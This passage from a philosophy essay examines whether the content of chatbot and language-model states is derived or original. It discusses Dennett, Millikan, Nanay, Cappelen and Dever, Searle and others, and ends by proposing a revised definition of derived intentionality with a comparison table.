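Dennett's claim that there are no deeper facts about content can be made without the word "derived". He imagines people who call an explosive gas in their marshes "glug". All the glug they have found is methane, but they know no chemistry. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of that family. Dennett thinks nothing in their past or in their heads settles which it means, and that all content is open to this kind of uncertainty.

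Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that some content is indeterminate but argues that the indeterminacy is local. She thinks evolutionary history fixes most contents within fairly close limits, and missing evidence about what evolution favoured doesn't make that history indefinite. On her view, "glug" might be vague between two gases without being vague between gases and trees.

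Millikan also argues that people rely on beliefs about design whenever they predict what a rational creature will do. Suppose only one corner of a sheet of paper is visible, and its marks match the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. It would be foolish to expect the rest of the sheet to match Stockholm unless someone had probably drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions give no reason to expect more unless selection or a designer made the creature sensible. Someone who has received correct directions from a chatbot for ten streets can reasonably expect correct directions for an eleventh only if training, or a map service, is the reason the first ten were correct.

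### White shirts and corkscrews

Nanay rejects Dennett's comparison for another reason. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he avoided dripping coffee on it, but nobody would call its colour derived. An outside influence on a thing's intentionality is therefore not enough to make that intentionality derived. Nanay thinks a computer's intentionality is derived because the programmer's work is enough to explain it. Similarly, the fact that someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to explain why it has that function.

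The comparison holds only if natural selection is sufficient to explain the functions of human minds. Some philosophers doubt that it explains any individual's traits. Elliott Sober imagines an animal with two offspring, one of which has a useful mutation while the other dies young. A grandchild has the useful trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, not because her uncle died. Karen Neander replies that selection helps explain traits when changes accumulate over generations. Nanay leaves this dispute open and argues that Dennett would face a problem even if Neander were right.

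Evolution selected the hearts of a person's ancestors, not her own heart. To explain her heart's function by selection, Dennett has to say that it is the same type of thing as theirs. He can't define that type by its function without arguing in a circle. He can't define it by shape, because fish and mammals have very different hearts and a malformed heart is still a heart. Defining it by shared descent also fails, because it would group an eagle's wing with the ancient amphibian foreleg it descends from. Nanay argues that counting only recent ancestors makes the definition circular again, since how far back to go depends on when the function changed.

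If this argument worked, everyone would have to give up explaining the function of a heart by natural selection, including the many philosophers who explain the frog's mistake that way. Nanay's point about the shirt is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on this biology.

Nanay's standard also casts doubt on the claim that a language model's intentionality is derived. A programmer's work may be enough to explain what a conventional route planner's states are about. But nobody designed a state such as W, the imaginary "wide shoe" state, and explaining what it is about would take the training text and the raters' choices as well as the engineers' work. Nanay remarked in 2006 that the success of learning systems was making it more promising to deny that computers' intentionality is derived. He does not claim in his paper to show that computers can't think.

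### An automatic procedure and meaningful text

If natural selection can produce content without having any of its own to pass on, an automatic training procedure might do so too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as artificial selection, in which the function of a set of weights depends on how it helped to reduce the loss. The pretraining procedure calculates how to change each weight and then changes it, so it has no thoughts about shoes that a chatbot recommending them could inherit.

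But pretraining uses material that already has meaning, such as runners' reviews, whereas flies meant nothing before frogs began to eat them. If an internal state comes to stand for roominess because thousands of people wrote "roomy", its content seems to derive from what those people meant, much as a photocopy's image derives from the original.

The network may also have content that the writers did not supply. Mallory argues that a word's embedding describes the contexts in which the word appears. If so, that content does not come from a runner's review, because the runner was describing a shoe. The strongest candidate for original content in the network would then be content about words, which is little help to someone who wants to know whether a shoe will fit.

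Training a chatbot on human feedback directly involves people's thoughts about shoes. But raters can cause a state in the chatbot to have a content they never assigned to it, as a trainer can with a guide dog. For example, raters who reward accurate prices might produce a state that tracks prices, even though none of them knows what a given shoe will cost next year.

The answer may therefore differ between states of the same chatbot. A price it copies from a catalogue has derived content. If Williams is right that pretraining rewards only probable text, whether W is about fit depends mainly on the raters, who mostly judge fit by reading reviews. W's content would then be largely second-hand, even though nobody assigned it.

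### A belief about quarks

Cappelen and Dever revived Dennett's comparison in 2025 without his theory of evolution. They imagine a woman, Alex, who thinks, "Quarks come in three colors," where "color" means a kind of charge. Her thought has this content because the English sentence already had it, and she became able to think about quarks by learning that part of the language. Its intentionality therefore looks derived.

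Alex's perceptual beliefs don't depend on English in this way. But Cappelen and Dever argue that her senses produce beliefs with particular contents because evolution selected those senses to represent those contents, so this content also comes from outside her. Since Alex obviously has beliefs, the outside origin of a chatbot's content can't prevent it from having beliefs.

They offer similar replies to anyone who insists that Alex's belief is intrinsically about quarks. If it is intrinsic despite its dependence on a community, a chatbot depends on the same community. If it is intrinsic because she could use "quark" to mean something else, a chatbot can also give a word a new meaning when asked. If it is intrinsic because she decides what to believe, they say chatbots do so just as much as people. This last reply is the weakest, because they offer little evidence that chatbots decide what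 to believe.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, answer a similar argument from Andy Clark. Clark claims that when someone pictures the overlapping circles mathematicians use to show that two sets share members, her mental image has its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention had to exist before she could form the image, but that this historical fact doesn't make the image's content conventional. Cars also had to exist before anyone could imagine one, yet a mental image of a car doesn't get its content from a convention. They add that people can agree that a white flag means surrender because they can identify the flag, but can't agree on what a pattern of neurons will mean when they don't know which pattern it is.

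Before researchers looked inside the taxi model, nobody could have agreed on what its patterns for street corners meant either. This argument against derived intentionality therefore applies to some of a network's states as well as a person's.

The comparison with cars works less well for quarks. Alex may know too little physics to distinguish quarks from other particles. If so, her thought is about quarks because she uses the word as physicists do, and if they had used it for something else, so would she. The content of her thought, and not just its history, depends on how other people use the word. Cappelen and Dever are right that much human thought gets its content from other people in this way.

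They are wrong about perception, though, because evolution has no thoughts from which perception could derive its content. In a footnote, they define "derived" content as content that originates outside whoever has it. By that definition the frog's response to flies is derived, and the word no longer distinguishes a commuter looking at her station from a sign that points to it.

Cappelen and Dever have shown that a chatbot's content could come from outside it and still be real. But it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that the case for intrinsic intentionality is just as strong for chatbots as for people. Alex's thoughts about quarks get their content from other people, but she can also see a bridge for herself, and a model that has learned only from text has nothing comparable to that perception.

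### A definition that doesn't assume the answer

Searle had already denied that externalism threatened his distinction. In a passage that Cappelen and Dever quote, he says that by "intrinsic" he means the real thing, as opposed to as-if intentionality and to derived forms "such as sentences, pictures, etc."

Cappelen and Dever ask what else belongs under the "etc." in the list of things with derived intentionality. The distinction counts against chatbots only if that list includes a chatbot's internal states and leaves out human ones, and they see no principled reason why it should. Searle is right that content can depend on the outside world without being borrowed, but Cappelen and Dever are right about the list, because examples such as sentences and pictures don't show how to classify something new.

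Some definitions settle the question of intrinsic and derived intentionality before anyone examines a case. Keshet defines intentionality as a relation between a subject and an object as presented to that subject, and calls it derived when outsiders attribute it to a system. If chatbots are not subjects, they lack intrinsic intentionality by definition. Choi identifies all intentionality, in brains and machines, with the existence of a general method that produces correct answers, which removes the distinction between intrinsic and derived.

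Haugeland's definition is fairer. As a commenter on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* notes, he called intentionality derived when it comes from the intentionality of something else with the same content. But this would count a woman's imagining of a bridge she saw yesterday as derived, because it comes from her own perception, so the definition should require the source to be someone else. A chatbot's new sentence about the Lantern Walk raises a second problem, because it may express something no one has ever thought, although every word in it has a conventional meaning. The revised definition, which mentions neither brains nor computers, should therefore count content as derived if other people's thoughts or conventions supply all of it or the parts that make it up.

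| Case | Does the content have a source outside the system? | Did other people supply the content or its parts? |
|---|---|---|
| A sign pointing to the station | Yes | Yes |
| A price that a chatbot copies from a catalogue | Yes | Yes |
| Alex's belief about quarks | Yes | Largely, if she relies on physicists' use of the word |
| A walker's sight of a bridge | Yes, in evolution and the bridge itself | No |
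| W, the "wide shoe" state | Yes, in training | Probably in large part, through reviews and ratings |
| The taxi model's pattern for its current corner | Yes, in training | Apparently not |

The taxi model was trained on routes from a map that people had made, but the routes did not include which corner the taxi had reached at each step. The model had to infer this, so if a pattern inside it represents the taxi's current corner, the model did not copy that content from anyone.

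The "if" is needed because the definition applies only to states that have content. Searle could reply that the taxi model's pattern represents nothing because the model isn't conscious, but that reply would rest on his view of consciousness rather than on the distinction between borrowed and original content.

Philosophers disagree about how much the distinction matters. Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, thinks that chatbots produce meaningful sentences but that, because chatbots lack original intentionality, it may make no sense to say that they understand or think. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, notes that even Adams and Aizawa accept that derived and underived representations differ only in how they get their content, not in the content itself. He concludes that the distinction isn't important for cognition.

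Menary's conclusion is hard to reject when borrowed content functions like any other content. For example, Alex can reason about quarks, change her mind about them and pass an exam on them, even though she borrowed the concept from physicists.
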